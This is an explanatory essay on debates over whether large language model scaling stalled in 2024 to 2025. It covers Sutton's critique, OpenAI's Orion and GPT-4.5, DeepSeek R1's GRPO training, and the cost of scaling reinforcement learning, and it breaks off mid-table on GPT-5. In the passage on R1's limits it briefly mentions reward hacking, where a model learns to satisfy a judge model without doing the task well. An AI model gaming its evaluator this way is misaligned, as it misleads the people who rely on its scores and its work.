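In September 2025 Sutton told Patel that LLMs were a dead end, which surprised many people who had cited his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of them. He said an LLM learns to imitate people, so it predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen. He does not accept next-token prediction as a real goal, because predicting text neither changes the world nor gets a response from it. He also argued that an LLM cannot learn on the job as any animal does, because after release it receives no reward indicating whether what it just did was right.

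He also used his own essay to argue against LLMs. They use enormous computing power but also depend on human knowledge, and he thinks systems that learn from experience will surpass them, just as earlier methods based on human knowledge were surpassed. DeepMind's Go programs are a good precedent. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without them.

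Patel objected that developers can combine imitation and experience by using pretraining as the starting point for reinforcement learning. This is a strong reply to the claim that LLMs never learn from consequences, since a model does so when it tries a thousand solutions to a programming task and learns from the ones that pass the tests. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra runs within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and reward, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

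The replies do little to rebut Sutton's point about learning after release. An LLM that runs a program and sees it crash will often try something else, so it does react to surprises. But it normally retains the lesson only while the text remains in its input or in stored notes, and its parameters do not change. Learning from experience is also much easier to arrange in Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner, than in a law office or a hospital. Sutton's objection is therefore most convincing as the narrower claim that LLMs lack continual learning. A developer could fully accept that claim and respond by adding continual learning to an LLM.

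### What 475 researchers thought

People often cite a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, as evidence that the field sides with the critics. In the survey, published in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Live Science paraphrased this as a judgment on scaling up LLMs, under a headline that called current models a dead end.

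In the survey question, "current AI approaches" is broader than LLMs, and "scaling up" excludes new training methods, new components and other additions. Someone who expects AGI to arrive as an LLM with continual learning and better memory could therefore have answered "very unlikely". Hassabis, who gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, would have found the question hard to answer. The result supports the claim that scale alone is not enough, but it does not show how many respondents believed that LLMs are the wrong starting point.

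The respondents also chose to answer, and they were mostly academics, not a random sample of those who build the largest models. They answered when reasoning models were only months old. Expert opinion in this field is also unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in another large survey the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, and that the framing of the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

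Russell, who helped to organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been incremental and expensive since soon after GPT-4. He said the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down". If he is right, a rival could have learned that scaling was failing and carried on, so its spending would not show what it believed. The survey gives no evidence about whether companies kept scaling for this reason.

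## Orion and GPT-4.5 disappoint (2024 to early 2025)

While critics debated what pretraining could achieve, OpenAI was testing this with Orion, the largest language model it had built. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that OpenAI's next model would improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

### What unnamed staff told reporters

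Nearly everything the public learned about Orion in 2024 came from anonymous sources. The technology news site The Information published the first account in November, and the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes its main passages in The Obsolete Newsletter. Altman had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. It might also cost more to run.

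Outlets that repeated the story differ on how early in its training Orion matched GPT-4. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024), which quotes The Information, gives 20%, while *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, gives 25%. The lower figure is probably the original. Dataconomy infers that the remaining 80% of training was unlikely to add much, because models improve fastest early in training.

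Bloomberg followed within days, in a report that TechCentral republished. Two people said OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September and Orion had missed the performance the company wanted. It did badly on coding questions it had not trained on, the kind of failure Marcus had long predicted. They also said Orion was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. This was a harsher verdict than The Information's, because GPT-3.5 was already well ahead of GPT-3. OpenAI declined to comment.

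Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was among the earliest champions of scaling, told Reuters on the record that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He knew the field well, but he had left OpenAI months before Orion's first round of training ended. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, also had far less money than its competitors, and Lovely points out that it stood to gain if people believed bigger budgets no longer helped.

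In December Sutskever went further in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data". His argument is about a shortage of text, and it leaves open whether a bigger model with more good text would keep improving. He also changed his dates for the end of scaling. In November 2024 he had called the 2010s the age of scaling, but a year later, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he said that it had run from 2020 to 2025, which would mean it was still under way when he gave the talk.

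The Wall Street Journal reported on Orion on 20 December. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* summarises the report as saying that the project was over budget, months behind schedule and not certain to work. TechSpot adds that development had taken 18 months. ITdaily's *GPT-5 model seems to be unable to meet expectations* says that two rounds of training gave weaker results than OpenAI had hoped for, and that the first went more slowly than planned. PYMNTS, TechSpot and ITdaily all describe Orion as the project to build GPT-5.

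### What OpenAI released

Altman announced on 12 February 2025 that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees as saying that OpenAI originally intended the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement they expected of a GPT-5.

Kahn also reported that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI built with its old pretraining method. OpenAI made the narrower claim that GPT-4.5 would be its last model without a chain of thought, meaning the last to answer without first writing out its working. In its launch post of 27 February, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI said it expected pretraining and reasoning to complement each other, with better pretrained models providing a stronger foundation for reasoning.

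OpenAI (2025) was less confident about GPT-4.5 in the system card, the technical document it published the same day. It described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and said that the model performed below its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Kahn noticed that OpenAI deleted the "frontier" line within hours, without explanation.

The table shows OpenAI's published scores and one score for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. OpenAI ran o3-mini at its "high" setting.

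| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | o1: 47% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 28% | 78% | o1: 55% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | o3-mini: 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | o3-mini: 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exams in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | o3-mini: 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | o3-mini: 10.8% |
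| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | o3-mini: 61.0%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 62.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by margins from under 4 points to 50. It did best on questions that depend on stored knowledge, where it also beat o1. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 37.1%, lower than GPT-4o's 61.8% and o1's 44%. On maths, where writing out the working helps most, its score was less than half of o3-mini's. The evaluation group METR tested an early version and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 30 minutes, which placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

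Ordinary conversation improved less clearly. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites an OpenAI chart showing that testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the kind of question. A result of 50% would mean no preference.

GPT-4.5's price was harder to defend. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Kahn put this at 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's price. Aaron Levie, whose company Box had tested the model, told Axios in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* that GPT-4.5 was about 20% better at extracting information from very large datasets. He thought banks and law firms would pay five or ten times more for models this powerful, but OpenAI charged more than that.

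OpenAI said at the launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the service that lets developers build on its models. AI Stats, a site that tracks models, lists it as discontinued on 14 July 2025, less than five months later. Altman had said at the launch that the company was out of graphics processors, the chips that run the models, so any chip serving GPT-4.5 was unavailable for other models or for training. The withdrawal suggests that GPT-4.5 was not worth its running costs, but does not show whether it was a better model.

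### Why the gain was small

A modest gain may be roughly what the scaling laws predicted. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's training compute at launch. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* guesses that it was ten times that of the previous model, because the launch post says new abilities come "with every new order of magnitude of compute". In the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, whatever the size of the starting model. If Orion did get ten times GPT-4's compute, its leaked early progress is also unremarkable, since a fifth of Orion's training would have used twice GPT-4's total compute.

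The increase in size from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was probably larger than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Kahn cites outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and 4 or 5 trillion for GPT-4.5. By those estimates, GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 was less than three times the size of GPT-4, so Altman had promised an equal jump from a smaller increase in size. The estimates could be badly wrong, and parameter counts are only a rough guide to compute.

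This explains outsiders' disappointment better than that of OpenAI's staff, who presumably knew how much compute Orion was getting and still expected more. But the staff were hoping for new abilities, and the scaling laws predict only loss. The launch post for GPT-4.5 gives test scores but no pretraining loss, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model fell short of the loss those laws predicted.

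A shortage of good text would have made the predicted gain smaller still. OpenAI employees and other researchers told The Information that companies were running out of high-quality data. OpenAI had also trained Orion on synthetic data (text produced by other models), and employees said this made Orion too much like its predecessors. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed a lack of coding data for part of Orion's weakness at coding.

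Published estimates differ on how close AI companies were to running out of public text. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* cites a June 2024 paper which predicted that, between 2026 and 2032, AI companies would use up all public text written by people. By that estimate, Orion should still have had text to spare. But LeCun puts nearly all the public text on the internet at no more than 30 trillion tokens, and at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 4 trillion parameters would need 80 trillion. This comparison may exaggerate the shortage, since 4 trillion is a guess and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. But much public text is repetitive or poor, so a developer can run out of good text long before using up the total supply.

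The Chinchilla formula predicts that giving Chinchilla ten times the compute but no extra text would cut its loss above the floor by only 18%, compared with 29% if the text grew too. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text could not cut it by more than 34%. A shortage of text could therefore have made Orion disappointing even if the scaling law held. This explanation has the most direct support of the possible causes, because people inside OpenAI gave it to two news organisations. The released model beat GPT-4o on both coding tests, but by then OpenAI had spent months on post-training.

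There is less evidence for engineering faults. The Journal's sources described a slow first round of training, but slow training does not necessarily produce a weak model. Hu and Tong mention hardware failures, power shortages and the difficulty of judging a model before the end of a training run that can last months. They describe these as general problems of large training runs and do not connect any of them to Orion. If faults were the main cause, the lesson for a rival would have been to do pretraining more carefully.

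The choice of tests also hurt GPT-4.5's reputation. Altman warned at the launch that it "won't crush benchmarks" because it was not a reasoning model. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet* says that it matched or beat the leading non-reasoning models on AIME and GPQA, and its AIME score was nearly four times GPT-4o's. Unfair comparisons can explain some of the cool reception in February, but not the November leaks, because OpenAI's employees were comparing Orion with GPT-4 and expected a bigger difference.

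### The same trouble at Google and Anthropic

Bloomberg's November report covered Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two said that Anthropic was having difficulty with Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model planned for its Claude 3.5 family. One of the two said the model beat the older Opus in tests, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. OpenAI's staff made nearly the same complaint about Orion.

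Other outlets also reported problems at Google. The Information wrote that Google was changing its methods after "similar challenges". The Verge reported that Gemini 2.0 had missed internal targets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*.

The companies' public statements were more positive. Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. By October, Anthropic had removed from its website a promise that 3.5 Opus was coming soon, which a spokesman called a marketing decision. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company still planned to release the model, but would not give a date. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe, and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. He also said he saw no evidence of progress levelling off. That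 is hard to reconcile with what the unnamed person said about 3.5 Opus, unless Amodei was judging by Anthropic's progress as a whole.

If the leaks are accurate, Google and Anthropic had learned from their own training runs by the autumn of 2024, without needing OpenAI's example, that bigger models were bringing smaller gains than they had hoped. Three months before GPT-4.5 came out, five people also told Hu and Tong that researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were working on their own versions of the technique behind o1.

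OpenAI's trouble with Orion may still have strengthened a conclusion that its rivals were already reaching, although none of the unnamed sources said that it did. A lab with one disappointing model does not know whether it made a mistake or reached a limit that every lab faces. Hearing that two competitors had the same problem makes a common limit more likely, and that is a better reason for a lab to change methods than its own mistake would be.

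### Had pure scaling hit a wall?

Marcus thought so. He published Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*

 on 12 February 2025, the day of Altman's announcement and two weeks before OpenAI released any scores. His evidence was the name. If Orion had been good enough to be GPT-5, he argued, OpenAI would have called it that, and releasing it now meant that the company could get no further with it. He concluded that pure scaling had failed, and that nobody could still believe in predicting a system's performance from its data and parameters alone. After the launch he called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger", as Kahn reported.

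Kahn's two former employees support Marcus's claim about the name. Marcus's larger conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the failed forecast was Altman's, and no published scaling law had predicted another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus was right that many people had treated the laws as if they did. In the same post, he called scaling useful and wrote that AGI would probably arrive some day, "with or without LLMs at the core". He did not claim that Orion proved LLMs to be a dead end.

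Altman had answered publicly in November, "There is no wall." Levie said his company saw no diminishing returns yet, though he expected the next gains to come from reasoning. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replies that pretraining is only one part of developing a model. Lovely thought the reports showed a plateau in pretraining, but he did not expect AI progress to halt. Both replies are compatible with the claim that pretraining alone is not enough.

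Some doubts about scaling were financial. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, asked an audience in October 2024 whether companies were really going to train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down," he said. Scaling can become too expensive to continue even if more spending would still bring some improvement.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made a similar argument after the launch, in a thread that Axios quotes. He wrote that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 at most problems. But he added that pretraining "isn't dead" and would become worth scaling again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. A rival that agreed with him would have moved compute from pretraining to reasoning without giving up on pretraining or LLMs.

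## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning become the things to scale (late 2024 to 2025)

Five months before it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI had begun offering the alternative that McGrew preferred. It released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time to think about each question, so the company, which was running short of good text, now had two other things to scale.

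The headline results came from AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

In competitive programming, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human contestants, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. But the gains were uneven. Human judges did not prefer the preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks, and ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's benchmark, found only modest scores on its puzzles. Three months later, o3 scored much higher on them.

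### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and hid the model's raw working from users, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained this model by RL alone, with no human examples of reasoning, to produce an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

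1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, showing its working.
2. A program checked the answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did keeping to the required layout.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
4. An algorithm adjusted the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and the tokens in worse-than-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

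DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times. The comparison in part 3 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Older methods train a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves a lot of computing power.

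Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so

correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update pushes the model towards the two correct answers and away from the six wrong ones. The push towards a correct answer is stronger when correct answers are rarer. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

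Now suppose that none of the eight is correct. The rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all eight are correct. A model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

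This is why the method needs a capable base model. If a model solves a question once in ten attempts, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success 81% of the time. At one success in a thousand attempts, this falls to 1.6%, and at one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success for the model to learn from. A network without pretraining would almost never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so RL would have almost nothing to reward. DeepSeek's researchers similarly say that their model could produce plausible attempts for RL to select from because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

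Results from other developers also suggest that the starting model matters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists three 7-billion-parameter models trained by RL directly from a base model. The one built on Xiaomi's MiMo scored 56.4% on AIME 2024, and the two built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math scored 43.3% and 36.7%. Their training recipes also differed, so the base model may not explain the whole gap.

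### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. DeepSeek first reported a single-answer score of 71.0%, the figure given in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any instruction to write more. It began to check its steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often while rethinking a problem. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both accuracy and length jumped. In his argument about accumulating errors, LeCun assumes that a model never repairs its mistakes. R1-Zero learned to repair some of them because the reward depended only on the final answer.

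R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was weak at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more RL, and further training on reasoning and ordinary text. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), only 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

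The method's main limitation is that it needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. For writing, it used another model as the judge and stopped after a few hundred steps, because longer training risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task well. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. Marcus's objection that reasoning models succeed where developers can generate unlimited verified examples is therefore a fair description of R1. The limit is less severe for tasks that are only slow to check, because developers can pay for more checking.

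### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL teaches a model anything that its base model could not already do. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

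pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of attempts allowed can change which model scores higher. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 5% of the time, while after RL the model solves one 80% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the RL model 40%. With 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model still solves only one.

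Yue's group found this pattern in real models. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had made some other solutions harder to find.

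*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models from Alibaba and Google and up to 1,024 attempts. It mostly confirmed the result, especially in mathematics, but a planning task called BoxNet was an important exception. The base model rarely solved BoxNet, and RL on mathematics problems raised the success rate of Alibaba's model from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On a programming test, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change. The narrowing that Yue's group found is therefore common in RL but not universal.

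Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies Alibaba's model used before and after RL, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After RL, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of items, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used a more efficient search. The base model might have found that search with more attempts, so the result does not prove that RL invents strategies. The researchers show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

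Whether RL adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable also matters less on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues pointed out that a small gain in reliability at each step greatly extends what a model can complete, so a model may gain no new abilities from RL and still finish jobs that its base model almost never could. And if a base model gets the right answer only once in a thousand attempts, users rarely have a way to pick it out.

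Yue's group did find that distillation, which means training a model on answers written by a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning. DeepSeek's scores, as cited in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), fit this finding. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation from R1, while one trained directly by RL scored 47.0%. Better RL recipes soon narrowed the gap. *DAPO* (2025) reports reaching 50% from the same base model with half as many training steps, although plain GRPO reached only 30% in the same experiments, and the replication survey lists another recipe at 60.4%. But distillation requires a stronger teacher, so it cannot explain how the best model in the world got better.

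Some claims of progress from this period were also unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several RL-trained versions of a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Most showed no significant improvement over the distilled model, including one whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%.

### Where the curve flattens

Pretraining had scaling laws, but in 2025 developers had little public guidance on what another million dollars of RL would buy. Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours trying to find out. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that the models solved. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

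R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times brings 99%, so the second tenfold increase in compute adds only 8% of the possible gain.

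The researchers used the curve to forecast scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model. The actual results closely matched the forecast. The ceiling for their best recipe, ScaleRL, was a 61% success rate.

That ceiling depended partly on engineering. Calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Many popular techniques only helped a model reach the same ceiling sooner, and some that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones. Khatri's group also found that a larger model had a higher ceiling. A flattening curve therefore means that one model has little left to gain from one set of training questions, and a developer can start again with a better base model. This supports McGrew's expectation that pretraining would become worth scaling again.

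The 2026 evidence on whether gains from RL flatten is mixed. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to two RL runs and then continued both to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics and code flattened as expected from the S-curve, but the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Forecasts were more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report of similar straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026. Such gains must eventually flatten, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but Meta's result suggests that a large model can keep improving at this rate through a large increase in compute before that happens.

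### Ord's price estimate

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL would become unaffordable long before it stopped working. He used the two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, each of which seemed to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more thinking time raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the line for RL was about half as steep, Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

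A later chart for o3 showed a roughly similar result, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The 10,000 figure is rounded, since the percentages Ord read off the charts imply a factor nearer 4,000 for o1 and 7,000 for o3, but the difference does not change his conclusion.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more compute than the last. Other researchers had estimated that getting the same improvement from longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times the inference compute, which by Ord's rule means about 1,000,000 times the RL compute. RL is so inefficient partly because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token.

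Scaling RL was still cheap at first because RL made up so little of the cost of training. When RL is 1% of the total, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. But in July 2025 xAI showed a chart in which RL for its Grok 4 model used about as much compute as pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 10. Ord thought one more cheap jump might be possible beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected developers to rely mainly on longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

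Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that scaling inference often gives better value than scaling RL, but questions the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 charts, and the charts had few points from which to measure a slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL curve is more than twice as steep as the GRPO curve. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so a factor of 10,000 would become 100, the same as for inference. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so this reduction may not carry over to larger training runs.

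Epoch AI also argues that the burden on users is temporary, because the price of a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to get the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. But people who want the best available model still pay for long reasoning.

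Models also needed RL before they could benefit much from thinking longer, so Ord's comparison cannot mean that longer thinking could have replaced RL from the start. As Ord says himself, RL taught models to use long chains of working productively, and a base model given a hundred times more tokens would waste most of them. Epoch AI adds that RL has let models do some tasks that they could not do before, however long they thought, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Yue's results.

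The 2026 results do not settle how much compute RL needs for a given improvement. Meta's chart for Muse Spark shows a straight line, as OpenAI's charts do, but Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how steep the line is. Cheng's experiments only doubled the compute, which is too small a range to test a claim about factors of 10,000. The estimate is still a good reason to doubt that RL can keep growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, but it is a weak basis for predicting when that growth must stop.

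### What the rivals were following

OpenAI's main rivals released reasoning models quickly:

| Company | Model | Release date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3, with its "Think" mode | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

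All of these came out before GPT-4.5, so its reception cannot have prompted them. DeepSeek released its preview less than two weeks after the first leaks about Orion in November 2024, which is too soon to have developed the model in response. Google, xAI and Anthropic had longer, and could have moved people or chips to reasoning because of the leaks, although Hu and Tong's sources said all three were already working on the technique that month. Google and Anthropic also had disappointing large models of their own, which gave them a reason to try something else whatever happened at OpenAI.

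There is good evidence that some of the work began before o1. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published that February, and used it to improve a mathematics model. *o1* (2024), an overview on the website LifeArchitect.ai, notes that Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published related research in August. That research found that a small model given extra computing while answering could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model can sometimes solve. The general idea was older. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast introduction from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, calls combining LLMs with the kind of RL behind Google DeepMind's AlphaGo "a holy grail for many leading AI labs".

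OpenAI's o1 proved that the idea worked at scale and gave rivals a score to beat. DeepSeek advertised its November preview as performing at o1-preview's level. Because OpenAI had kept the method secret, rivals still had to work out how to do it, and DeepSeek's researchers describe two other approaches they tried and abandoned early in R1's development. The speed of the releases is weaker evidence of earlier work than it seems, since a company with a strong base model could add RL for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

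The rivals most likely followed an OpenAI success, o1, using research that several of them had already begun. OpenAI's trouble with Orion may have made the change more urgent, but o1 gave them a much clearer reason for it. Of the four lessons a rival could have drawn, they chose to keep LLMs and scale something other than pretraining. DeepSeek's method in particular needed a large pretrained language model to start from.

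## GPT-5, Gemini 3 and what rival labs chose (2025)

OpenAI's main rivals had all released reasoning models by the spring of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, after its rivals had made several of their biggest decisions of the year. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, so the launch was a poor test of scaling, though many people treated it as one.

### What Altman had promised

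Altman had raised expectations himself. In February 2025 he promised that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be "similar" to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Futurism reported after the launch. He had said much the same about Orion a year earlier. But in Tokyo, also in February 2025, he said that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use RL, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 were products of pretraining, according to a translation on LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 5*. Ten days later he announced that GPT-5 would combine several OpenAI technologies, including o3.

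In April Altman delayed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeated a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but judged none of them good enough. By August, those models had already given users much of the improvement over GPT-4.

### What GPT-5 scored

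GPT-5 was a group of models. A fast one answered most questions, a slower reasoning model took the hard ones, and a program called a router chose between them. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI published these scores:

| Test | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
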